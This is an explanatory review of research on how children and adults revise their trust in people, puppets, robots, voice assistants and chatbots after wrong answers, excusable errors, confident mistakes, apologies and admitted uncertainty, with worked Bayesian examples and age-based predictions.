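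A strong expectation that Tracy would be right only some of the time also doesn't fully explain the adults' choices. Suppose an adult starts as if Tracy had already given 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, and so expects her to be right 65% of the time. Three errors would lower that only to 57%, but by then the adults were following Tracy less often than chance. They may instead have changed their minds about what kind of informant she was. Someone who guesses between two cups is wrong three times in a row only one time in eight, so after the third error it is reasonable to suspect that she isn't just guessing. By the end, nearly all the adults thought she had misled them on purpose, compared with about half of the children.

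Adults might also have suspected a trick from the start and expected Tracy to mix true claims with false ones. Their ratings of her intelligence rose after her first error, which fits this. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because people who clicked at random would have stayed at chance throughout. Still, this is a single comparison, using a game designed for young children.

Ronfard and Lane think adults may also be slower to trust again, because they ended up with a worse opinion of Tracy. She never started giving right answers, so the study couldn't test this. Slight evidence for it comes from the four-round game, where older children were less likely than younger ones to follow her in the last round.

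### Reputation against experience

Most people have heard something about a chatbot before they try it. Bhatti, Lane and Ronfard (2024), in *Updating trust*, studied how children combine what they have heard about an informant with what they see. Before an 11-round sticker game, they told children aged four to eight that the informant was honest or dishonest. In the first study, with 201 children, she was wrong in the first five rounds and right in the other six. In the second, with 144 children, she was right as often overall as in the first, but she was mostly wrong for five rounds and then mostly right.

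Her reputation strongly affected children's choices in the earliest rounds, when they had little other evidence. When her record later made it hard to predict whether she would be right, only children of about seven and older still used what they had heard about her. This is a sensible way to use a reputation, because hearing that the informant is honest can decide the choice when the two cups seem about equally likely, but shouldn't change it when the record clearly favours one cup.

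A chatbot's reputation should therefore matter most to a user in the first few days and whenever its record is mixed. It could matter for much longer if the user rarely checks the answers.

### The prediction for a lone chatbot

Errors should lower reliance less when a person has only one source than when a better one is also offering answers. This should hold mainly when rejecting an answer leaves the person with nothing. If an alternative is as easy to take as Tracy's other cup, even one early error may be enough to make people switch. An error should lower reliance much less when it follows a run of answers the user knows to be right than when it comes early.

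Trust should also recover after a few right answers, if the user sees them. Children in the sticker game heard Tracy's next claim whether or not they trusted her, but an adult who stops using a chatbot after a mistake won't see its later correct answers.

Finally, adults should be slower than school-age children to abandon a system that keeps failing. This prediction is the least certain because it rests on one study, in which the informant was a person and most adults decided she was lying.

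## Errors with an excuse, admitted ignorance and misplaced confidence

Tracy looked into both cups before she named the wrong one, so nothing in the sticker game explained her mistakes. Other mistakes have a cause the listener knows about. If a friend gives the wrong train time from memory, her mistake is poor evidence about what she will say after checking a timetable.

### A puppet who could only feel the toy

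In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009) tested whether 67 children aged three to five make this kind of allowance. They hid one of two toys in a tunnel with a window in its side and an opening at the end for reaching in. Some pairs differed only in colour, so a player had to look to know which toy was inside, and others differed only in hardness, so a player had to feel the toy. The children practised both checks and were told which one worked for each pair.

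Each child then saw a monkey puppet get three toys wrong. For 35 children, the puppet had made the useless check each time, such as feeling a toy that only its colour could identify. The rules required every player to name a toy on each turn, so the puppet had to guess. For the other 32 children, the puppet had made the right check and was wrong anyway.

In the last two rounds, the child made the useless check and guessed. The puppet made the right check and always contradicted the child's guess. Among the 35 children who had seen the puppet make excusable mistakes, 25 believed it both times, compared with 11 of the 32 who had seen it make mistakes without an excuse. Over the two rounds, children sided with the puppet 80% of the time if its earlier mistakes had been excusable and 50% of the time if they had not, the rate expected if children had ignored the puppet and guessed.

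Both puppets had been wrong three times out of three. The formula for learning from a record should count only answers of the same kind, and a blind guess is a different kind of answer from a report of what one has seen. The puppet with the excuse had no record for reports, so the children were right to give it a chance. A learner who counted blind guesses as reports would expect either puppet to be right only one time in five.

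In a related experiment with 97 children, *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?* (Robinson and Nurmsoo, 2009) used a puppet whose mistakes came from false beliefs. Children were more willing to give up their own well-founded expectation to believe this puppet than to believe one that had been wrong despite having full information. Children who could explain that the mistakes came from a false belief were also the most likely to believe the puppet later.

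Children don't always make allowances, though. Nurmsoo and Robinson describe an earlier study of theirs in which two speakers misnamed familiar objects, one while blindfolded. Once the blindfold was off, children were no more likely to believe that speaker about a new object than the one who could see all along, even though they understood why the blindfolded speaker had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that children may be stricter about names, which they will go on using, than about which toy is in a tunnel, or that the usual naming task may lack the social cues that get children thinking about what a speaker knows.

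### Near misses and borrowed answers

Mistakes also differ in size. Someone who calls a lion a tiger shows more knowledge of animals than someone who calls it a car. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) reports that a 2010 study by Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson found that four- to seven-year-olds take the size of an error into account. By this measure, a chatbot that gives Sydney as Australia's capital has made a fairly small mistake, even if the question is easy.

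Right answers can also mislead, because an informant may have had help. Einav and Robinson went on to study this in *When Being Right Is Not Enough* (2011). The Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough* describes the procedure. Two puppets named every picture of a familiar animal correctly, but one got all its answers from a teddy bear. The experimenter then took the bear away and showed the child a picture of a mongoose. Three-year-olds were equally likely to choose either puppet to tell them what it was, while four- and five-year-olds tended to choose the one that had answered without help.

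A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is much like the puppet that had Ted's help. Its accuracy with search on is weak evidence of its accuracy with search off. Like the three-year-olds, who trusted the unaided puppet no more than the one with help, a user may overlook this difference, and will then trust the chatbot's unaided answers too much.

### Ignorant or unhelpful?

An informant may give a wrong answer because they have limited information, or because they know the right answer and choose not to give it. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) presents a mathematical model of a listener who considers both possibilities. The listener starts with some expectation that the informant knows the answer and some expectation that the informant means to help, and revises both after each answer.

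In the version that Eaves and Shafto set out, an object has four possible names. An informant who knows the object has the right name in mind, and one who doesn't has picked one of the four at random. A helpful informant says the name they have in mind. An unhelpful one says one of the other three. The chance that the listener hears a wrong name is therefore:

| | Means to help | Means to mislead |
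|---|---|---|
| Knows the name | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't know the name | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The two figures in the bottom row are equal because an ignorant and misleading person sometimes gives the right name by accident. One time in four, they have the right name in mind and avoid it. Otherwise they have a wrong name in mind, and two of the three alternatives to it are also wrong. Their chance of giving a wrong name is therefore 1/4 + (3/4 × 2/3), or 3/4.

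Suppose a woman in a quiz gives the wrong name for an object, and two listeners know the right one. Her friend is 90% sure she means to help but only 60% sure she knows the name. Her opponent has just seen her glance at the answer card, and so is 90% sure she knows the name but only 60% sure she means to help.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each combination by its chance of producing a wrong name. For the friend, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06 for knowing and misleading, 0.4 × 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.27 for ignorant and helpful, and 0.4 × 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.03 for ignorant and misleading. These add up to 0.36, so the probability that she knows the name is now 0.06/0.36, or 17%, and that she means to help is 0.27/0.36, or 75%. The same steps give the opponent's figures.

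| | She knows: before | After | She means to help: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 60% | 17% | 90% | 75% |
| Opponent | 90% | 83% | 60% | 10% |

The friend decides that she doesn't know, and the opponent decides that she is trying to mislead. They should also behave differently from now on. It would make sense for the friend to believe her once she has looked the name up, but more information would do nothing to reassure the opponent. (The example treats knowledge and helpfulness as fixed. In the full model both can vary from one answer to the next, so a single error doesn't rule out an informant who is usually knowledgeable and helpful.)

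The model also shows why an excuse protects trust. If the listener can see that the informant has no way of knowing the answer, only the bottom row of the first table applies. Helpful and unhelpful people are then equally likely to answer wrongly, so a wrong answer is no evidence of the informant's intentions. It is also no evidence of what the informant will know when better informed. The puppet that had only felt the coloured toy should therefore lose no trust.

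The children's response to the other puppet fits less well. A player who has made the right check and is still wrong three times in a row looks like a deceiver. The puppet then contradicted every guess the children made, so any who suspected deception should nearly always have kept their own answer, but the children did so only half the time. Perhaps they thought the puppet was silly rather than deceptive.

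Shafto and colleagues fitted the model to four sets of experiments, including the ones with accurate and inaccurate speakers and with the child's own teacher. Four-year-olds behaved as if they mildly expected a stranger to be knowledgeable and helpful, with a probability of about 60%. To match three-year-olds, the researchers had to raise the expectation of help to 90%. This difference matters most in an experiment where someone told children that a puppet was "a big liar" before it pointed to one of two cups. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds kept following the puppet.

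That analysis couldn't have shown that three-year-olds also think differently about knowledge, because the researchers kept that setting at the four-year-olds' value. Eaves and Shafto later let both settings vary when they fitted the model to 24 sets of results from 11 studies, with participants aged from eight months to adulthood. Expectations about help again changed clearly with age, but expectations about knowledge did not. The adults in the longer sticker game fit this trend, since nearly all of them ended up thinking that Tracy had misled them on purpose.

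### Being sure and being wrong

A speaker can also warn the listener in advance by admitting to a guess. Psychologists call speakers well calibrated if they sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, refers to how well the listener's trust fits the source.) *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found in two experiments that, among adults, an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it.

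Tenney's group then compared adults with five- and six-year-olds in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011). Participants heard about two witnesses who disagreed over which boy had hit a ball through a window. Both witnesses were sure whom they had seen and that it had been sunny. One was also sure the ball was red, while the other thought it might be blue. At first, adults and children both tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything. Participants then learned that it had been sunny but the ball was white. Adults switched to the witness who had been unsure about the ball, while children stayed with the one who had been sure.

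Adults stopped making this distinction when they had to do a second task at the same time. Like the children, they then favoured whichever witness was more confident overall. A person who reads a chatbot's answer while doing something else may likewise be impressed by its confident tone and overlook how often it has sounded confident and been wrong.

Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, found some sensitivity at a younger age. In one experiment, 84 children aged four to eight watched two women say with complete confidence what was in a series of boxes, though only one of them had looked inside. When the women later named new animals that both could see, children preferred the one who had looked 58% of the time. This preference was weak, though reliably above chance, and by itself it could just mean that children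 like to learn from someone who has known things before.

*Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence. In its first experiment, 296 adults met a cartoon woman who said which of two blocks would make a machine play music. She said either that she knew or that she was guessing. For some participants, her block then failed six times out of six, while the other block worked every time. She came back with two new blocks and said that she knew which one would work, whatever she had said before. The odds that participants would believe her were about a third as high if she had claimed to know the first time as if she had admitted to guessing.

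In a second experiment, with 277 adults, when a woman's first claim was right, whether she had been sure or guessing made no difference to her credibility. When it was wrong, she lost a good deal of credibility if she had been sure. If she had said she was guessing, the loss was small and not statistically significant.

Confidence helped the woman when the evidence was less clear. Some participants in the first experiment saw her block work two times out of six and the other block two times out of three. Several of them kept preferring her block if she had been sure of it, and her earlier confidence made no clear difference to whether they believed her about the new blocks. So a confident mistake seems to reduce trust in a speaker more than an unsure one only when the listener can tell that it was a mistake.

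Gelpí and colleagues explain the adults' choices in terms of speakers' self-knowledge. In their model, a speaker with self-knowledge sounds sure only when they know the answer, while a speaker without it is as likely to sound sure as unsure, whether or not they know it. A confident error therefore suggests that the speaker lacks self-knowledge, so their next "I know" is weaker evidence that they do know. A wrong answer that the speaker called a guess suggests that they have self-knowledge.

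Young children didn't reason this way. After seeing that the woman's first claim was wrong, 78 three-year-olds were about equally willing to believe her whether she had been sure or guessing. In another experiment, 49 four-year-olds had to choose between two women who had both been wrong, one who had been sure and one who had guessed. They picked the guesser no more often than they would have by chance.

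These results put the change at different ages, perhaps because the tasks demand different things. Birch's children could see that one woman had no grounds for her confidence, since she hadn't looked in the box. The confident woman in Gelpí's study told three-year-olds that she had played with the blocks a lot, so she seemed to have good grounds until her block failed. Children may begin to distrust a speaker who plainly couldn't know at around four or five, and only after six distrust one for being sure and turning out to be wrong. In a 2017 experiment that Gelpí and colleagues describe, four-year-olds trusted a speaker who had admitted ignorance over one who had been confidently wrong. This needn't be an exception, because the speaker who only said "I don't know" hadn't made a mistake.

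### When a chatbot says it isn't sure

If adults judge AI systems as they judge people, a confident mistake should reduce trust in a system more than a mistake that came with a warning. Research on AI broadly supports this. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered people's trust in a system over many later interactions. When the system was overconfident about only one type of question, trust fell for that type.

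Warnings can also lead people to reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model prefaced answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Users became less confident in the answers and accepted fewer of them, which helps only if most of the answers they reject are wrong.

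Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person who could see the finished pattern told an AI system which pieces to place, and the system chose from 24 similar-looking pieces. The 210 participants took the person's role and judged whether the system had picked the right piece. Most participants couldn't see the system's board and had to rely on its messages, which often just repeated the person's vague description. With these ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all.

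For another group, the researchers added a precise description of each piece and an expression of doubt on wrong placements. These participants accepted only 36% of the wrong placements, or 18 in 50 instead of 39, and still accepted 74% of the right ones. They were telling right placements from wrong ones, not just distrusting everything, although they were judging recordings and their decisions didn't affect the game.

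However, the researchers knew which placements were wrong when they chose where to put the doubts, whereas a working system has to choose for itself. When Poelitz and colleagues based the doubts on the model's own uncertainty, participants deferred to the doubts without making better decisions, and the doubts could do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty was hardly related to its mistakes. Given one wrong placement and one right one, it was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

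In the terms of Gelpí's model, a system like this lacks self-knowledge, and a listener does best to ignore its tone. If it expressed doubt more often, people would accept fewer of its answers, good and bad alike. Hedges are useful only to the extent that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. The puzzle is a hard test, because the system has to work out which piece someone means from a few words, and a model may judge its own answers better on other tasks.

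Accurately warning users that an AI system is unsure may not improve their decisions if they have no better basis for deciding. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which people appropriately followed an AI system more when it displayed high confidence and less when it displayed low confidence. The participants' decisions did not improve, because they and the system found the same cases hard.

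Language models usually give no warning that they might be wrong. Those in the puzzle study asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of the instructions they received. Training may be part of the reason. Models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and some researchers argue that people give lower ratings to answers that express doubt. If a chatbot sounds sure of nearly everything, its confidence on any one question is little evidence that it is right, so a confident mistake should count against it no more than any other mistake.

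### Guessing at the excuse

The children in the tunnel game could see why the puppet was wrong, but someone who catches a chatbot in a mistake can seldom tell what caused it. The question may have been ambiguous, the user may have forgotten to attach a document, or the model's training data may have been out of date. The model may also have had all the information it needed and still got the answer wrong, which is the kind of error the children didn't excuse.

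Whether the mistake should affect later trust depends on which of these is true, and the user has to guess. A user who always blames their own phrasing will go on trusting a system that keeps failing, while one who never considers that possibility may give up a system that would have been right with the document in front of it. Asking the chatbot what went wrong doesn't settle this, because its explanation, like a robot's apology, comes from the same source whose reliability is in doubt.

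A chatbot's intent is even harder to judge, because it may have nothing like a wish to help or mislead. A user who suspects bias may be thinking of the company that trained the chatbot. In that case, it can be reasonable to suspect its answers about the company's products but not its recipe conversions.

An excuse based on missing information is easier to check. The user can supply it and ask again, preferably about something they can verify. If the chatbot is still wrong, missing information no longer explains the error.

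## Robots and voice assistants that give children and adults wrong answers

In the experiments described so far, nearly all the informants were people or puppets with human voices. Applying the results to AI assumes that people judge a machine on its past accuracy much as they judge a person. Researchers have tested this assumption by using a robot or a voice assistant as the informant, and two teams also gave adults the same task as the children.

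### Four right answers and then four wrong ones

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a word-guessing game online. Each participant's partner was either a young woman called Anne or a small humanoid robot called Nao. In each of eight rounds, the screen showed an unfamiliar object and three invented names. The partner suggested one of the names, the participant chose one, and the screen showed whether each of them was right.

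The partner made four right suggestions, then four wrong ones. After each wrong one, some partners admitted the mistake ("oops I made a mistake"), some admitted it and apologised, and others taunted the participant ("ha ha I told you the wrong one"). The two kinds of partner and three reactions made six groups, each with 28 children and 28 adults.

The table shows how many participants chose the name their partner suggested. Someone guessing would choose it 33% of the time. The round 1 figures are for the two kinds of partner, and the later figures give the range across the six groups.

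| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, with no record yet | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| Round 6, after one error | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Round 7, after two errors | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Round 8, after three errors | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most people in every group still followed the partner after one error, but far fewer did after two. The formula for learning from a record gives a partner with four right answers an expected accuracy of 71% after one error, 63% after two and 56% after three. A learner who thought the partner's accuracy was fixed would therefore have followed it to the end. Many participants seem to have concluded, correctly, that something about the partner had changed.

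Adults lost trust in the partner more slowly. The researchers measured each participant's loss of trust as the share of the first five rounds in which the participant followed the partner, minus the share for the last three. The average loss was 0.45 for six- and seven-year-olds and 0.33 for adults. The difference was small compared with the variation among individuals, but it agrees with the result of the longer sticker game, where the informant was human.

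Flanagan and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern, in which preschoolers and adults are more trusting than six- and seven-year-olds. The evidence for the preschool side is weaker, because four- and five-year-olds' loss of trust didn't differ reliably from that of either other group. Older children followed an inaccurate partner less often than younger ones did, but they had also followed an accurate partner less often, so they may be warier in general. The best evidence that they are harsher about errors comes from round 6, where older children were much less likely than younger ones to follow a partner who had just admitted a mistake without apologising.

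The results on how trust changed over the game are exploratory, because the researchers had planned to compare the groups round by round and chose this analysis later. An experimenter guided the children over a video call, while the adults played unsupervised. The adults had attention checks, but a bored adult might still have kept clicking on the partner's suggestion, which was marked by an arrow on the screen. The game lasted only about ten minutes, and participants may have realised that the partner was a recording.

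### Taunts, admissions and apologies

In round 7, children's odds of following a partner who had taunted them were less than a third of their odds of following one who had admitted a mistake. Only two of the 28 children taunted by Anne followed her in that round, well below the rate expected from guessing. They were avoiding her suggestions rather than just ignoring them, which is sensible when an informant means to mislead.

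After two taunts, 15 of 28 adults still followed Anne, even though adults judged the taunting partners to be malicious. Perhaps they suspected a bluff, or thought the researchers were testing whether they would keep trusting her. Their patience was a poor response to a partner who had announced that she was giving wrong answers, though it looks reasonable when a partner makes honest mistakes.

Apologies had a narrower effect. Six- and seven-year-olds were more willing to follow a robot that apologised than a person who did, with odds about three times as high. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children this age expect people to apologise out of politeness, and so take a robot's apology as more sincere. But the threefold estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above one to about ten. It also comes from one of several comparisons between small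 subgroups. In the sticker game, Tracy's apologies made no difference.

Even a sincere apology is weak evidence that the next answer will be right. The apologising robot was wrong in all of the last four rounds, so a child who forgave it did worse in the game. An apology would be better evidence if machines that apologised were more likely to correct themselves, but a designer can make a machine apologise without changing anything else.

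Adults in the word game responded similarly to all three reactions, but in other research, how a robot explained a failure did matter to adults. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a 2025 experiment, a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard and then explained why. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, every aspect of its perceived trustworthiness recovered. When it said it had knowingly chosen the fastest route, participants regained belief in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. They responded to the human and the robot in the same way.

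Offering to make up for a failure may restore trust better than words alone. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation restored trust in a robot most effectively after repeated violations. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot that denied its actions made people more uncomfortable than one that apologised or offered compensation. Apologies worked better on people who were already trusting, who may most need caution. These results mostly concern what people say about a robot, which can differ from whether they act on its next answer.

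A robot can also report a problem before making an error. Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Help Me?*, had 100 children aged six to ten play a treasure-hunting game beside a robot that ran on a language model. Four times, the robot announced that its camera had disconnected or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then either guessed or asked the child for help. Children rated the robot that asked for help as more trustworthy than the one that guessed (2.72 versus 2.43 on a scale from 0 to 3). But the robot and the child searched separate grids, so the children never had to rely on the robot.

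A friendly manner might even make a robot's errors more damaging. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes research published in 2026 by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues, who propose that people may see a socially expressive robot's error more as a social offence than a technical fault. Users may feel let down by a machine that behaved like a friend.

### Do machines lose more trust than people?

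Whether their partner was Anne or Nao made no overall difference to children or adults in the word game. Experiments with younger children have had mixed results. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 children in Singapore, aged three to five. Each child saw either a robot or a person name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. Children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate people. The older children also distrusted inaccurate robots and people about equally, but the younger ones trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate person.

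*Living in a digital ecology* found a similar difference among 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. Each child interacted with a voice assistant, a robot or a person that had been accurate or inaccurate. Children's trust in the machines depended on whether the machines had been accurate, but they generally trusted people, even those who had been inaccurate.

These results help explain why three-year-olds in the sticker experiment by Jaswal and colleagues kept believing an adult who misled them aloud, but soon stopped following a misleading arrow. The adult's speech may not be the whole reason, because Li and Yow's robot also spoke and young children were still stricter with it. Their leniency may be partly towards people. Preschoolers may see more meaning in what people do than in what robots do. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not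 robot gaze* (2026), they inferred what a person liked from where the person looked, but didn't do the same for a robot.

In other studies, children seem to favour the robot. In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person who gave conflicting names for new objects. Children preferred the answers of whichever one had been right about familiar objects, and leaned towards the robot if both had been right. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the preference for the robot was stronger in younger children, while older ones increasingly preferred the person.

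Researchers in Canada found the opposite age pattern. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had three- and five-year-olds choose between a competent robot and an incompetent person. The five-year-olds tended to follow the robot, and did so again when the researchers replaced the humanoid Nao with a small truck-shaped robot (The New Daily, 2023). In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) ran two studies with informants that didn't speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person. Five-year-olds relied on accuracy, even though the robots showed little sign of having a mind.

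### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because a child can prefer robots at first and still stop trusting them when they make mistakes. Children in Stower's study preferred the robot when both informants had been right, so that result doesn't show how children respond to a robot's errors.

In the first experiment of *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 90 children aged four to six and 30 adults chose between a woman and a Xiaomi smart speaker without knowing how accurate either was. Children and adults preferred the speaker overall, and adults did so most. In the second experiment, which also included three-year-olds, the experimenter said which informant would be right, and both then named three familiar things. When the smart speaker gave wrong names, such as "shoes" for a pair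 of pants, people of every age chose the woman.

The number of informants matters too. Li and Yow gave each child a single informant, and young children often go along with a lone person who has been wrong. In Stower's study, children could believe the robot instead. Children should therefore be lenient towards people mainly when they have no other informant to believe. This can't explain why the Canadian three-year-olds hesitated to choose an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, but it fits the results for older children.

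Children may also explain the same error differently depending on who makes it. In the study by Stower and colleagues, they tended to think the inaccurate person, but not the inaccurate robot, was doing things on purpose. They may therefore excuse the person's mistakes as a game but take the robot's as a sign that it is broken. But if children think the person means to mislead them, they should trust the person less, as they did with Anne. Children had little reason to see the errors in the word game as playful, since their partners said outright whether the errors were accidents.

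Results also depend on whether researchers record whom children ask or whose answer they accept. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 five- and six-year-olds get information about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or a person. Children preferred to ask the Echo, but when the two contradicted each other, they showed no preference for either one's answer. Asking a machine may be more fun. Mao's *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?* (2025) tested 107 Chinese children aged four to six. They tended to choose an inaccurate robot to ask about physical science but then endorse the person's answer. Recording only whom they asked would have overstated their trust in the robot.

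The person in these experiments was usually a stranger, and children may respond differently to someone they know. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes children siding overwhelmingly with their teacher over the internet, even when the teacher was wrong. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. Li and Yow had about 30 children for each combination of informant and track record, and roughly half as many in each age group. With groups this small, a difference can easily appear at one age and not at another by chance.

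### Playing with a robot in the same room

A child may react differently to a robot across the table than to one in a video. In *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), 94 Italian children aged three to nine played a guessing game with a Nao robot and, on another day, with a person. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, and the partner guessed where it was before the child did. The partner guessed right until the child had followed its guess three times in a row, then wrong until the child had rejected its guess three times in a row, and then right again. Each stage lasted at most ten rounds.

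Overall, children trusted the robot and the person about equally. After a partner made errors, children took about 1.2 rounds longer to start following that partner again than they had at first. This supports the prediction that trust recovers when people see more right answers, although more slowly than it first grew.

Three-year-olds were the most trusting. They trusted the person more than the robot, and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more, but these differences appeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether children understood that people can hold false beliefs. The result for three-year-olds agrees with Li and Yow's, while the result for seven-year-olds is evidence against the idea that children are always at least as strict with machines as with people.

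In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues introduced three- to five-year-olds to two identical-looking robots, one of which misnamed familiar objects. The children trusted the accurate robot more in some tasks, but the study did not reproduce other findings from experiments with people and puppets. Of these studies, it is the closest to a choice between two chatbots, and it only partly supports the prediction that people will favour the chatbot with the better record.

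Children don't seem to treat some robot failures as wrong answers. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), a robot failed to understand children three times in a row. The children rephrased their requests and became more emotional, and some ignored the robot for a while or went to find an adult. Yet the errors didn't affect their opinion of it. A parent who later asked a child about the robot might not learn that the child had stopped using it.

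Children may also go along with a machine when they can see that it is wrong. *Children can be swayed by robot peer pressure, study says* (Johnson, 2018) reports on an experiment modelled on Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. Children who repeat a robot's wrong answer in that situation are relying on the robot, though they may do so because they want to fit in, not because they believe it is right.

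### Whether the machine seems to have a mind

The evidence is mixed on whether children hold errors against a machine only if they think of it as a kind of person. Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman found that young children's trust in an accurate robot was related to their belief that it had a mind. In The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they call this belief "a critical factor" in whether young children trust what a robot tells them.

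Flanagan and colleagues looked for the same relation and didn't find it. Children who believed their robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more. Adults who thought the robot could think, or found it more humanlike, trusted it less. The adults may have wanted something closer to a reference book. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that beliefs about agency helped to explain children's trust in voice assistants and people, but it reports no such link for robots.

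Children can tell a robot's mind from a person's and still not act on the difference. Even the three-year-olds in the doll game thought that Nao could perceive and know less than a person, but they followed its guesses about as often as a person's.

A better understanding of minds may make children more cautious. In Mao's study, children who were better at reasoning about the minds of people and robots were less inclined to trust an accurate robot. Di Dio and colleagues also found that children who understood false beliefs followed their partner less. That was sensible in the doll game, because the partner hadn't seen where the doll was. However, older children understood false beliefs better and trusted less, so age could explain much of the link.

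Children's trust in a robot may depend more on what kind of mind they think it has than on whether they think it has one. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, told children aged six to nine about robots that looked the same apart from their colour. One could understand and remember things, another could feel happiness and love, and a third could feel hunger and pain. When the robots disagreed about the name of a new object, children from about seven and a half favoured the one that could understand things over the one with emotions. Younger children showed no clear preference. None of the robots had a record of right or wrong answers, so the experiment shows only children's initial trust. On factual questions, an older child might at first trust a chatbot that adults describe as clever more than one they describe as caring, and the chatbot's answers could then confirm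 or undo that impression.

### The prediction by age

People will probably judge machines on their record at least as strictly as they judge other people. When children under about five treat the two differently, they are usually stricter with the machine. In the word game, adults treated a robot and a person alike. The main exceptions are that children of six or seven were more forgiving of an apologising robot and, after a statistical adjustment, more trusting of Nao in the doll game. Both results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

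Distrust of a source that makes mistakes should peak in the early school years, not in adulthood, at least when there is only one source. The exact age of the peak is uncertain because Flanagan and colleagues tested no children older than seven, and in the doll game the nine-year-olds were the least trusting. A child in the first years of school should therefore give up sooner than an adult on a voice assistant that keeps failing. Flanagan and colleagues note that adults have even followed a faulty robot during an emergency evacuation.

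Adults may switch to a more accurate source sooner than children do. Li and colleagues found that when a smart speaker was wrong and a woman was right, adults were more willing than children to ask the woman.

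## Children who meet false claims in e-books, search results and chatbots

In most experiments so far, a child who doubted an informant could only reject the answer or turn to someone else. Someone who doubts a chatbot can also check its answer, for example by looking up the capital of Australia. If the source is usually right, checking is often better than rejecting, because it catches errors without discarding correct answers.

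Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, tested whether hearing false claims leads children to check more. In their first study, 60 children aged four to six used an e-book on a touchscreen and said whether each of its 12 statements about animals was right or wrong. For half the children, all 12 were true. For the other half, four were plainly false, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes". Each statement came with an accurate picture, so the child could see that the zebra was black and white.

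The next chapter was about zorpies, an alien species the researchers had made up. It stated that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses. The child tapped one to remove its glasses, then chose to accept the statement, reject it or check another zorpie.

Children who had heard only true animal facts checked 2.2 zorpies on average, while those who had heard some false ones checked 6.6. These averages overstate the effect on a typical child, because several children in the second group checked all 20 or nearly all. When the researchers gave less weight to extreme values, the difference was about one zorpie. It was still statistically reliable, even when they counted anyone who had checked more than eight as having checked eight.

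The second study, with 62 children aged four to seven, replaced the e-book with a simulated search engine. Each animal fact came from a different search result and was spoken in a different voice, and between 0% and 80% of the facts were false. Children checked more zorpies when more of the facts had been false, especially the older children, and the seven-year-olds most of all. Because no single speaker had made all the mistakes, the children seem to have judged the search results as a whole. However, the evidence for a gradual increase is fairly weak, because there were only 12 or 13 children for each percentage of false facts.

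The statement about zorpies was true, and 115 of the 122 children in the two studies eventually accepted it. Hearing falsehoods had made children more careful, but it generally did not stop them from believing what they then saw. But six of the seven children who rejected the statement had heard false animal facts, so a few may have become too suspicious.

### How much checking is enough?

Since no zorpie broke the rule, the experiments couldn't show whether the extra checking would catch a false claim. Orticio and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the zorpies had a different number of eyes. They used the number of zorpies each child in the first study had checked to calculate how often that child would have found at least one exception. At every percentage, children who had heard falsehoods would have found an exception more often.

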